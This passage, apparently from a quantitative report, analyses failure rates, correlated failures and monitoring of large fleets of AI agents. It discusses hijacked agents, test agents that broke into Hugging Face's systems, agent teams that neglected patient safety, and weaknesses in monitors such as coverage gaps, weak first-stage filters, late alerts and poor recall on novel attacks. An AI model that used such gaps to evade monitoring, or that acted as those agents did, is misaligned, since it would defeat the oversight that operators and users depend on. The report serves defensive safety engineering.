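Agents that learn from experience could easily break this assumption. *SEAR* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, found that agents do learn from experience, although part of their apparent improvement came from trying more often. Useful skills saved in an agent's library raised its success on later tasks, but wrong beliefs also carried over. The library added little when a model almost always failed. This offers some reassurance that learning won't make very hard milestones much easier to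 pass, but less about steps that are rare only because the agent seldom makes a certain mistake.

Prepared test states can also differ from those an agent reaches by itself. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents worked from outdated experience. They succeeded 46% of the time when the experience came from their own earlier work, and 88% of the time when researchers had written it and included a step that checked the result. The agents copied the checking. When the written experience left out that step, they succeeded 58% of the time.

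In a milestone test, testers who use the written history with the check will overestimate the risk of a catastrophe whose steps require skill. They will underestimate the risk if the steps are mistakes, because the agents failed 54% of the time after their own work and only 12% of the time with that history. If the same ratio applied to each of three mistakes, the catastrophe would be about 90 times as likely as the testers estimated.

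Even without any learning, p may not be one fixed number. In *LEAF* (2026), robots controlled by Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 45 of 102 first attempts. Fresh agents with no memory then retried the 57 failures, and succeeded in 11 on the second attempt and 3 more on the third. If every case had the same 44% chance of success, about 25 should have succeeded on the second attempt, so the chance evidently varied a great deal from case to case.

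A test's average success rate can therefore hide situations in which a step is much more likely. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that their limits may not hold if only the average is low, because a hidden factor shared by all the steps could make them all likely at once.

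## When many agents fail for the same reason

A hidden factor can link failures across different agents, as well as across the steps of a single agent. The 10,000 agents in the example fleet are copies of one model, so they have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They probably also have the same basic instructions, use the same tools and receive updates on the same day. If an email with a hidden command fools one of them, it will probably fool many others.

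Engineers call this common-cause failure. In *Common Cause Failures*, lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, Rausand splits the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the same thing happened to several items. To find coupling factors, engineers look for similarities in design, software, procedures or surroundings. Copies of one agent have nearly all of these in common.

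Failures with a shared cause can happen at different times. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors that may fail a long time apart after their room becomes too humid. Similarly, agents that read the same outdated price list could each make a wrong payment when their next invoice comes due. A cascade is different because one failure causes the next, as when a hijacked agent sends malicious messages to other agents.

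The wording of instructions can be a coupling factor. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities in batches, and some batches used different versions of the prompt. For one model, the errors of two answers from the same batch had a correlation of 0.65. Subtracting each batch's average error brought the correlation close to zero for every model. Evidence of common-cause failures among agents in real use is still limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

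### One failure at a time or all at once

Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day. A shared trigger with the same daily probability gives the same average, but the pattern is completely different:

| | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pattern | One agent every 100 days | All 10,000 agents once in about 2,700 years |
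| Chance of any failure in ten years | Nearly 100% | 0.4% |

Which of these patterns is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If each failure is a duplicate payment of $100 that the operator can easily refund, both patterns cost a dollar a day on average, and the operator has little reason to prefer one over the other.

Often, though, 10,000 simultaneous failures do more than 10,000 times the harm of one. A hospital that loses its records can send patients to a neighbouring hospital, unless that hospital has lost its records too. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gives the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the stock market. If harm grew with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, the shared trigger would be 10,000 times worse on average.

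For some harms, the shared trigger is better. If all 10,000 agents know the same secret and one publishes it, the others can't do much further damage by publishing it again. The harm then depends on how often at least one agent fails, and that happens far less often with the shared trigger. An operator that wants to avoid any incident would prefer the shared trigger for the same reason.

When agents fail independently, the operator can also look for the fault after the first failure and perhaps correct it before the next. A shared trigger may affect the whole fleet before the operator has any warning.

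A failure budget of one catastrophe in ten years is therefore ambiguous. If each agent's failure counts separately, the shared trigger causes 36.5 failures per decade on average, far over the budget. If simultaneous failures count as one catastrophe, the average is 0.004 per decade, far under it. An operator could avoid this ambiguity by also setting a limit on how many agents may fail in a single event. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar distinction for banks, treating one faulty agent as a model risk problem and a fleet that shares a model as a financial stability problem.

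### The beta-factor model

The most common way to put a number on common-cause failure is the beta-factor model, which the IEC 61508 standard prefers. It splits each item's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = λ(independent) + λ(shared)

β = λ(shared) ÷ λ

Beta (β) is the share of an item's failures that come from a common cause. If β is 10% in the fleet above, an agent somewhere in the fleet fails on its own about once every 111 days, and all 10,000 agents fail together about once every 27,000 years.

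Engineers mainly use the model to work out how much a backup helps. If each of two safeguards fails with probability q, then:

chance that both fail ≈ β × q + ((1 − β) × q)²

Operators who divide a failure budget among several safeguards multiply their failure rates, which assumes that β is zero. The table shows what happens otherwise, if each safeguard fails one time in 1,000:

| β | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
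|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even with a β of 1%, the third safeguard adds almost no protection. The same arithmetic applies to the hidden factor that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn about in multi-step failures. If that factor is present with probability r and alone decides whether two steps succeed, the agent completes both with probability r, rather than the r² expected if the steps were independent.

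Common-cause failures are so rare that engineers seldom have enough data to measure β. IEC 61508 instead provides a checklist for estimating it, with about 40 yes-or-no questions about factors such as physical separation, different technology and different maintenance staff. The estimated β is between 0.5% and 5% for the part of a safety system that makes decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for parts such as valves. These ranges are for industrial equipment, and β could be much higher for copies of one AI model, which would score poorly on the questions about separation and diversity.

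The model also assumes that a shared cause affects either one item or all of them. In a fleet of agents, a malicious email might reach only 200, and a faulty update might reach only a third of the fleet. Rausand also points out that the model keeps the total failure rate fixed, so an engineer who lowers β by removing a shared cause appears to raise the rate of independent failures. A variant, the C-factor model, avoids this by defining the rate of shared-cause failures as a fraction of the independent rate.

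Measuring how often pairs of agents fail together isn't enough to predict how often all of them will. Suppose three agents each fail half the time, and any two of them fail independently. All three could fail together a quarter of the time or never, and the figures for pairs would be the same in both cases. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found a milder version of this problem in real models. All 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%.

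The format of the questions mattered too. Every model missed the same ten of 79 science questions when the models had to write their own answers, but no question was missed by every model in multiple-choice form. Agents mostly do open-ended work, so multiple-choice tests may make their errors look more independent than they are.

### What dependence does to testing

Testers often run an agent many times in the same scenario, because writing new scenarios takes work. The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would provide the same information. We can calculate it by applying Kaur's correction for prompts written from one template to runs of one scenario. For 100 scenarios with 100 runs each and a correlation of 0.5 within a scenario, the effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 198. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would put the upper bound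 on the failure rate at about 1.5%, compared with 0.03% if all 10,000 runs were independent.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,818 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

To see why, suppose one scenario in 50 is dangerous and the agent fails half the time in it but never in the others, so its overall failure rate is 1%. A hundred runs of a dangerous scenario would almost certainly expose the problem, but after the first few runs of a safe one, the rest add little information. The test has a 13% chance of containing no dangerous scenario, which is about the same as the 14% chance that 198 independent runs would contain no failure.

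The effective sample size is only a rough guide for failure-free tests, because the correlation doesn't fully determine the chance of seeing no failures. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a formula for the case where failure probabilities vary smoothly between scenarios, following a beta distribution (which is unrelated to the beta factor). With the same 1% failure rate and correlation, the chance of no failures in the 10,000 runs is 0.6%. That is much lower than 13%, but still far higher than the chance for 10,000 independent runs, which is practically zero.

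In METR's data, repeated runs of a real task tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. The expected figure would be about 60% if every run were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task.

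Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length can explain this without one run influencing another. Zhao, who uses the same figures, assumes that the runs are independent once the task is fixed. Either way, a tenth run of the same task adds little information about other tasks. The data measure whether agents finish their work, and nobody knows whether harmful actions are equally consistent.

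Adding agents to a test doesn't help show how rare a shared trigger is if testers have to wait for it to come from outside. To show that such a trigger occurs on less than one day in a million, they would need 3 million trigger-free days, or about 8,200 years, whether they watched one agent or 10,000. If testers can produce the trigger themselves, they can try thousands of different malicious emails on a single copy and learn something about the whole fleet, because the agents are similar.

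### Whether agents can check one another

Agents can catch each other's mistakes only if they make different ones, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies.

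Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which gives an effective sample size of 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At this correlation, adding more judges could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Many of the items were ones on which people disagree, so the models might share fewer errors on clear-cut questions.

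The chance that two checkers both accept the same false claim depends on their error rates and on the correlation between their errors. If both have the same error rate, p, the formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, reduces to:

chance that both are wrong = p² + correlation × p × (1 − p)

In experiments with 15 models, pairs from different families had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. If each model had an error rate of 10%, pairing models from different families would lower the chance of a shared error from 4.2% to 3.3%. Independent checkers would share an error only 1% of the time. In the experimental data, the improvement was proportionally smaller, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it disappeared when the models' internal activity was read in another way.

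For rare errors, p² is tiny, so the correlation has almost the same effect as β. If two checkers each miss one harmful action in 1,000 and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, they both miss the same action about 260 times as often as independent checkers would.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Testers ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The method misses cases where both models confidently accept only the false claim, so its count of shared errors is a minimum.

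Agents in a team can also fail because each leaves a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, in which all nine ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, but no program could do both. The researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models.

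With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught sepsis 59 percentage points less often than the single agents' programs, missing about 16 more of the 28 cases in the test. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 points or less for the two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A test of a single agent therefore doesn't predict how a team will behave, even with the same model.

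Diffusion of responsibility seems to be the main explanation for the sepsis results. The manager split the work into eight parts, and programmers responsible for one part often never ran the finished program on patient data. When they noticed missed cases, they were less likely to fix them. A model that read the transcripts recorded whether anyone in each team had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap between single agents and teams. For the news task they accounted for only 16%, which could have been chance.

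The researchers then tried different ways of organising the teams. The table shows how much each raised the safety score above that of the ordinary team, averaged over the five models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation:

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |
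| Team with a safety lead and a written safety specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Team with a safety lead only | 26.4 | 1.5 (may be chance) |
| Team with a written safety specification only | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (may be chance) | 4.3 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The specification seems to have worked differently from the lead. It made the individual parts of the program more cautious but didn't make teams test more.

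These teams were forced to choose between safety and cost, so the results don't measure failure rates, and all the models came from Anthropic. The results still suggest that nine agents can be a weaker safeguard than one. A safety lead can make sure somebody checks the team's result, but it may miss the same errors as the other agents if it runs on the same model.

### Different models

An operator can limit the size of a common-cause failure by running the fleet on more than one model. If half of the agents used a second model, a trigger that affected only one model would strike 5,000 agents instead of 10,000. But if each model had its own trigger with the same daily probability, such events would happen twice as often. The average number of failures would stay the same, so the operator would benefit only if large events do disproportionate harm.

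Using models from different companies does not reliably produce different errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed somewhat more on their errors. But in the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. An operator would have to compare the models' errors on its own tasks, and even if those differed, the agents might still fail together if they share instructions and tools.

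The second model may also be worse than the first. When Chen had three models vote on the answers to a difficult test, the vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model alone, because the weaker models could outvote it. Mixing did help when the models were of similar quality. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, and a mixed group of three was about 3 points more accurate than three answers from the best model. The operator would also have to test each model separately, which roughly doubles the amount of failure-free testing needed.

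According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of insurance for AI agents, most application developers keep a backup with another provider. The backup keeps agents working when a provider goes offline, but it doesn't stop a working model from making a bad payment. If many operators choose the same backup, an outage will move their agents to the same model at once.

### Staggered updates

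An update can introduce the same fault into every agent at once. Suppose a new version makes 2% of agents delete their stored memory the first time they wake. If the operator updates a whole fleet of 10,000 agents, about 200 will lose their memory. If it updates 100 agents first, about two will lose their memory, and the operator has an 87% chance of seeing at least one deletion in time to stop the update.

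This works for common faults but can miss rare ones. If the new version adds a one-in-a-million daily chance of failure, the first 100 agents would run for an average of 27 years before one failed. A fault that needs an outside trigger could also stay hidden until every agent had the update. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that even a flawless new model can change the risks by giving agents new abilities.

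Staggering updates also has a drawback when an update fixes a security hole, because the agents that wait remain open to attack. An operator could send urgent fixes to all agents quickly and introduce new models slowly, but it would sometimes have to choose between speed and caution before it knew whether a fix was safe.

### Limits on simultaneous action

Operators can also limit how many agents act at the same time. Each agent in the example fleet wakes every 15 minutes. If they all woke on the quarter hour, a harmful document in a shared folder could reach 10,000 agents within seconds. If their timers were spread evenly, about 11 would wake each second. If the operator then took three minutes to notice the problem and stop the fleet, 2,000 agents would be affected instead of 10,000.

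A limit on irreversible actions would also protect against triggers that wake all the agents at once. At Anthropic's figure of 0.8%, the example fleet takes about 8,000 irreversible actions an hour. A limit of 16,000 an hour, enforced minute by minute, would rarely delay normal work. If a shared fault made every agent attempt one irreversible action at the same moment, only about 800 of those actions would go through in the first three minutes. The limit doesn't protect against a failure that takes a single action, and it helps only if somebody notices the problem in time.

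The main drawback is that agents sometimes have good reason to act together. When a storm closes an airport, thousands of users may want their agents to rebook flights within minutes, and those at the back of the queue could lose their seats. An exception for urgent actions would solve this, but a faulty or hijacked agent might label its actions urgent.

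## How much of an agent's activity must be monitored

A limit on simultaneous actions gives the operator more time to respond to a failure, but someone still has to notice it. In a large fleet, another AI model, the monitor, usually examines the record of a run first and flags the run if it looks harmful. The monitor's recall is the share of failures it flags among those it examines, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs it flags. The share of runs it should examine depends on whether the operator wants to estimate how often a failure occurs, discover new kinds of failure, or catch each failure in time to limit the harm.

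### Sample rates for different purposes

Estimating the rate of a common failure takes little monitoring. The precision depends on how many failures the monitor finds, and 96 are enough to get within 20% of the true rate, as in the calculation for self-driving cars. The example fleet makes 960,000 runs a day. If minor failures occur at their budgeted rate of one in 3,500 runs, a monitor that misses nothing has to examine 336,000 runs, or 1.2% of a month's activity, to find 96. For a failure that occurs in one run per million, the same monitor would have to examine 96 million runs, which takes 100 days at full coverage and 27 years at 1%.

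To discover a new kind of failure, the monitor has to catch it only once. The average wait is:

mean time to first detection = 1 ÷ (failures per day × share inspected × recall)

A failure that occurs in one run per million happens 0.96 times a day in the fleet. With a recall of 80%, the monitor first catches it after about 130 days on average if it examines 1% of runs, and after 1.3 days if it examines all of them. An operator who wants a 95% chance of catching the failure has to allow three times as long.

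Limiting the harm from each failure is much more demanding, because the monitor can't catch a failure in a run that it never examines:

| Share of runs inspected | Mean time to first detection | Failures by then, on average | Share of all failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.6 years | 1,250 | 0.08% |
| 1% | 130 days | 125 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 13 days | 12.5 | 8% |
| 100% | 1.3 days | 1.25 | 80% |

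The third column is 1 ÷ (share inspected × recall), so it doesn't depend on the failure rate or the size of the fleet. A fleet ten times as large would reach its first detection ten times sooner, but after the same number of failures. A 1% sample may be fine for duplicate calendar entries, but the operator needs to examine every run in which an agent could pay a stranger.

### False alarms

Suppose the monitor examines every run and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It then raises 960 false alerts and 0.77 real ones a day, so about one alert in 1,250 is real. If a person needs ten minutes to check an alert, checking them all takes 20 eight-hour shifts a day. Each reviewer would see a real failure about once in 26 shifts and might well stop looking carefully.

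The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = (f × recall) ÷ (f × recall + (1 − f) × false alarm rate)

Here f is the share of runs that contain a failure. Published tests of monitors usually set f far too high. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of systems that detect hijacked or abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

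The researchers then trained their own detectors. One gave a hijacked session a higher score than a harmless one 88% of the time. When attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. If attackers hijacked one session in a million, it would raise about 250,000 false alerts for every true one.

Common failures are much easier to flag accurately than rare ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that a simple detector flagging 10% of runs found 72% of those in which an agent reported success but had failed. Half of its flags were correct, which was possible because about 7% of the runs were false successes of this kind. For a failure that occurs in one run per million, a detector with the same recall and false alarm rate would be right about once in 75,000 flags.

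In practice, the number of alerts that people can check determines the threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) expresses this as choosing the threshold that gives the highest recall without exceeding a fixed false alarm rate. If the fleet's reviewers can check 50 alerts a day, the limit is about one false alarm per 19,000 harmless runs. Even when the average rate is acceptable, one group of users may get far more false alarms than the rest.

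Some monitors can't reach such a low false alarm rate at any threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that many monitors give only a few different scores. If a monitor scores each run from 0 to 10 and gives a 10 to one harmless run in 1,000, its false alarm rate can't fall below 0.1% unless it flags nothing.

### Cheap screening before careful review

Careful review is expensive. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent about $400,000 on AI models to help investigate. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, so the average was roughly $300 per transcript, although part of the money went on analysing a message board the agents had used. The transcripts were often millions of tokens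 long, and a run of 25 actions would cost much less to analyse. But even at a fraction of the price, people could not read everything. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) cites an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts.

Checking every action is affordable if each check is cheap. According to *Escalate or Close* (2026), a fast model called Jev could check every request to a web service for signs of an attack for about $93,000 a year, assuming ten million requests a day. The example fleet takes 24 million actions a day. If checking an action cost as much as checking a request, checking them all would cost about $223,000 a year, or $22 per agent.

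Operators therefore arrange monitors in stages, where each stage examines only what the previous one flagged. If the stages make independent errors, their recalls multiply and so do their false alarm rates. The table applies this to the example fleet, with invented but plausible figures for each stage:

| Stage | Runs examined a day | False alarm rate | Recall | Runs passed on a day | Real failures among them |
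|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap screen | 960,000 | 5% | 90% | 48,000 | 0.86 |
| Language model reads the whole run | 48,000 | 2% | 89% | 960 | 0.77 |
| Agent investigates files and logs | 960 | 1% | 90% | 10 | 0.69 |

People now receive about ten alerts a day, and one in 15 is real. If a language model costs five cents to read each run, the cheap screen lowers that bill from $48,000 a day to $2,400. Overall recall falls to 72%, since each stage misses some of the real failures.

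OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system with similar stages. Activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it works, come first. They are followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work in which a probe followed by a language model performed nearly as well as the language model alone and cost little more to run than the probe.

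*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) sent its second stage the cases closest to the middle of the probe's scores, where the probe was least certain. If only one run in a million fails, a run in the middle of the fleet's scores would almost certainly be harmless, so the operator would have to send the highest-scoring runs instead.

The first stage is the weak point because later stages never check the runs it rejects. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested low-compute filters for a system that finds pop-ups covering web pages. Filtering out half the pages before they reached the main model lost about a third of the real pop-ups, so the paper recommends running the main model on every page when a miss would be serious. In *Escalate or Close*, the first stage passed on the 20% of requests it rated most suspicious. For one kind of attack absent from the training data, the whole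 system caught 19% with a very simple first stage and 79% with a small language model as the first stage, while Jev alone caught 99%.

The multiplication also fails if the stages make the same mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two prompts to the same model amount to a single, slower detector. A harmless run that sets off the first stage will then probably set off the second, so the number of false alerts hardly falls. Recall drops less than it would with independent stages, because the second stage also catches most of the failures that the first one caught.

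### Inspecting risky runs more often

When an operator can't afford to examine everything carefully, it can examine risky runs more often than others. About 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, by Anthropic's estimate, which makes 192,000 such actions a day in the example fleet. If each is in a different run, a fifth of all runs contain one. Suppose the operator inspects 20% of these runs and 1% of the others, and that inspectors recognise every failure they see. The table shows a month with 1,000 failures of some common kind, 900 of them in the risky runs:

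| Type of run | Share inspected | Failures | Failures found | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an irreversible action | 20% | 900 | 180 | 5 | 900 |
| Other | 1% | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The operator has inspected 4.8% of all runs and found 181 failures. Dividing 181 by 4.8% would give an estimate of about 3,800, nearly four times too high, because the sample contains so many risky runs. To correct for this, the operator gives each failure a weight:

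weight = 1 ÷ (chance of inspecting that run × recall)

With perfect recall, the weights are 5 and 100, and the estimate is correct on average. This is importance sampling applied to real runs instead of altered models. The operator also discovers new failures faster. If nine in ten failures occur in risky runs, the inspectors see 18% of all failures, compared with 4.8% if they choose the same number of runs at random.

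The estimate can still be unstable, because each failure found in the low-risk group counts as 100. Inspectors could easily find none or two instead of one by chance, which would change the total by 10%. If the operator stopped inspecting low-risk runs, the estimate would miss every failure there. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) mixes in random sampling, which prevents this under-coverage and limits how large the weights can get. A random sample of all runs is also the best protection against being wrong about which runs are risky.

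The best order for human review may depend on more than risk. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that it should also depend on the size of the harm, the resources the review takes and whether the reviewer can still do anything about it. For example, a suspicious payment that the bank will hold until noon deserves attention before an equally suspicious one that has already gone through. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends that people spend less time on tasks where an AI judge's ratings predict human ratings well.

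### A test that can run every day

An operator with a failure budget will want to check regularly whether the fleet is exceeding it. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow this, because their 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single check at a sample size fixed in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps checking will eventually get a false alarm. They use tests that remain valid however often someone checks the results.

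The simplest of these compares two failure rates. Let b be the budgeted rate per run, and suppose the operator wants to know if the true rate has reached 2b:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. For every run without a failure, multiply the score by (1 − 2b) ÷ (1 − b), which is slightly less than 1.
3. For every failure, double the score.
4. Raise the alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains such scores as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each run that failures are more frequent than the budget allows. If they aren't, the gambler can't expect to profit from any bet, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. Raising an alarm at 20 dollars therefore keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, however long the test runs.

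The example fleet's budget for major failures is one in 350,000 runs, or 2.7 a day. A day of harmless runs multiplies the score by 0.064. If the true rate is twice the budget, the fleet has about 5.5 major failures a day. Six failures on the first day would raise the score to 4.1, five on the second would raise it to 8.5, and six on the third would raise it to 35, well above the alarm threshold. At the budget for hazardous failures, which is 100 times lower, the same test would typically take nine months to detect a doubling.

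A long good record makes this test slow to detect a rise in failures. After a year exactly on budget, the score would be so close to zero that a doubled failure rate would take about ten more months to trigger the alarm. Zhou and colleagues describe versions of the test that also check for a change partway through the record. An operator could instead restart the score every month, but each restart would bring a new 5% risk of a false alarm.

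The test also assumes that, regardless of how earlier runs went, the next run is no more likely to fail than the budget allows. A malicious email that reaches 200 agents breaks this assumption and would set off the alarm at once. The operator should investigate, but the alarm wouldn't show that the average failure rate had doubled. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied related methods to real forecasts, where observations depended on one another. A detector meant to limit false alarms went off in all 135 trials at every threshold tested. The paper recommends trying the test on clean data first and deciding beforehand on a response that does little damage if the alarm is false.

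### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI has published some of the few figures on monitoring at scale. In March 2026, it reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with its most capable model at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor received all of the agent's inputs, actions and written reasoning. In five months it examined tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of an agent's work on a task. None triggered an alert at the highest severity, and about 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

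"Tens of millions" is vague, so the calculation here uses ten million. By the rule of three, no failures in ten million trajectories put the upper bound at 3 in ten million if the monitor catches everything. If it catches only half, the bound doubles:

| Monitor's recall | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Failures a year this allows in the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 3.3 million | 105 |
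| 50% | 1 in 1.7 million | 210 |

The fleet's budget allows ten hazardous failures a year and one catastrophe in ten years. Five months of almost complete monitoring at one of the largest AI companies therefore can't show that a fleet of 10,000 agents would stay within either limit. With 50 million trajectories, the figures in the last column would fall to 21 and 42. They would also be lower if OpenAI's trajectories average more than 25 actions, which is likely for coding agents. However, an office worker's coding agent doesn't face the same emails and payments as a personal assistant.

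The moderate alerts are more useful for estimating rates. A thousand alerts in ten million trajectories is a rate of one in 10,000, and the random error on a count that large is only about 6%. But an alert isn't a confirmed failure, and the monitor may have missed some failures.

The unmonitored 0.1% came mainly from custom or local set-ups. That is 10,000 trajectories in every ten million, and because they aren't a random sample, the monitor could have missed every case of a failure that occurs only in those set-ups.

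METR and the research group Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring over three weeks. They estimated that the system was set up to cover only about 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026). *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) adds that this range is very uncertain and applies to agents that run through one of OpenAI's programming interfaces. The figure for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was 99.2%.

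Gaps in coverage reduce the share of failures caught, just as low recall does. A monitor with 80% recall that covers 75% of runs catches 60% of failures, if the uncovered runs are no more dangerous than the rest. They were more dangerous in the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI's monitoring system was not running on the agents that broke in. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report, which concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

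### Agents that act at night

A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours in which an always-on agent can act. At night, its user is asleep, so nobody is likely to notice a problem by accident and stop the agent.

If a monitor flags an agent in the example fleet at 11 p.m. and nobody reads the alert until 8 a.m., the agent completes 36 more runs in those nine hours and takes 900 actions, about seven of them irreversible. If someone reviews the alert within 30 minutes, the agent completes two more runs and takes 50 actions, of which an average of 0.4 are irreversible. If a shared fault affects the entire fleet, the agents take 72,000 irreversible actions over the nine hours, compared with 4,000 in half an hour.

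A run in the example fleet takes less than two minutes, so even a half-hour response comes too late to save the run in which the failure starts. Only an automatic response can stop that run in time, though people can still prevent further damage in later runs.

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, measured whether monitors raise the alarm early enough for that. They had language models write records of coding agents that begin a task normally and then do something harmful, such as copying secret data. Among the failures a monitor detected, they counted how often its alert came within three steps of the first harmful step. In the example fleet, three steps take about 14 seconds.

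A monitor with 847 fixed rules detected 86% of the harmful records, but only 23% of those alerts came within the three-step window, which was no better than random timing. More than three quarters of them came before the agent had done anything wrong, so they were false alarms that happened to fall on a harmful record. The monitor gave a timely and correct warning for about 20% of the failures (86% × 23%), which is a more useful figure than the 86% detection rate. Monitors that interpreted what the agent was doing had much better timing.

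An operator could suspend an agent automatically as soon as the monitor flags it. With 960 false alarms a day, this would interrupt up to a tenth of the fleet daily, and users would soon object. The staged system raises only ten alerts a day, so hardly anybody would notice the suspensions. But an agent would keep running until the last stage had finished, so the stages have to be fast. A compromise is to delay only irreversible actions after the first suspicious score and let the agent do everything else until a later stage decides. Some urgent payments would then go out late, but the user may mind that less than a wrong payment.

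### Recall on failures nobody has seen

All these calculations depend on recall, which nobody can measure directly for a kind of failure that has never occurred. Testers need known failures to measure it, so they usually rely on past incidents and simulated ones. OpenAI says it tests its monitors on both, audits current traffic, and has experts look for weaknesses.

Detectors that catch most known failures may miss new ones. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of hijacked agents and tested them on another with different tools and tasks. None did better than chance, even though one type was nearly perfect when it was both trained and tested on the second collection. A language model that judged whether each action served the user's request did much better, perhaps because it hadn't been trained on either collection. But with an openly available model and standard settings,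 about nine in ten of its alerts would be false if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

*Escalate or Close* found a similar gap. When simple rules that used no attack data did the first screening, the system caught at least 89% of each family of attacks held back for testing, but only 73% of a set of recent real attacks and 29% of the attacks in that set that got around a login.

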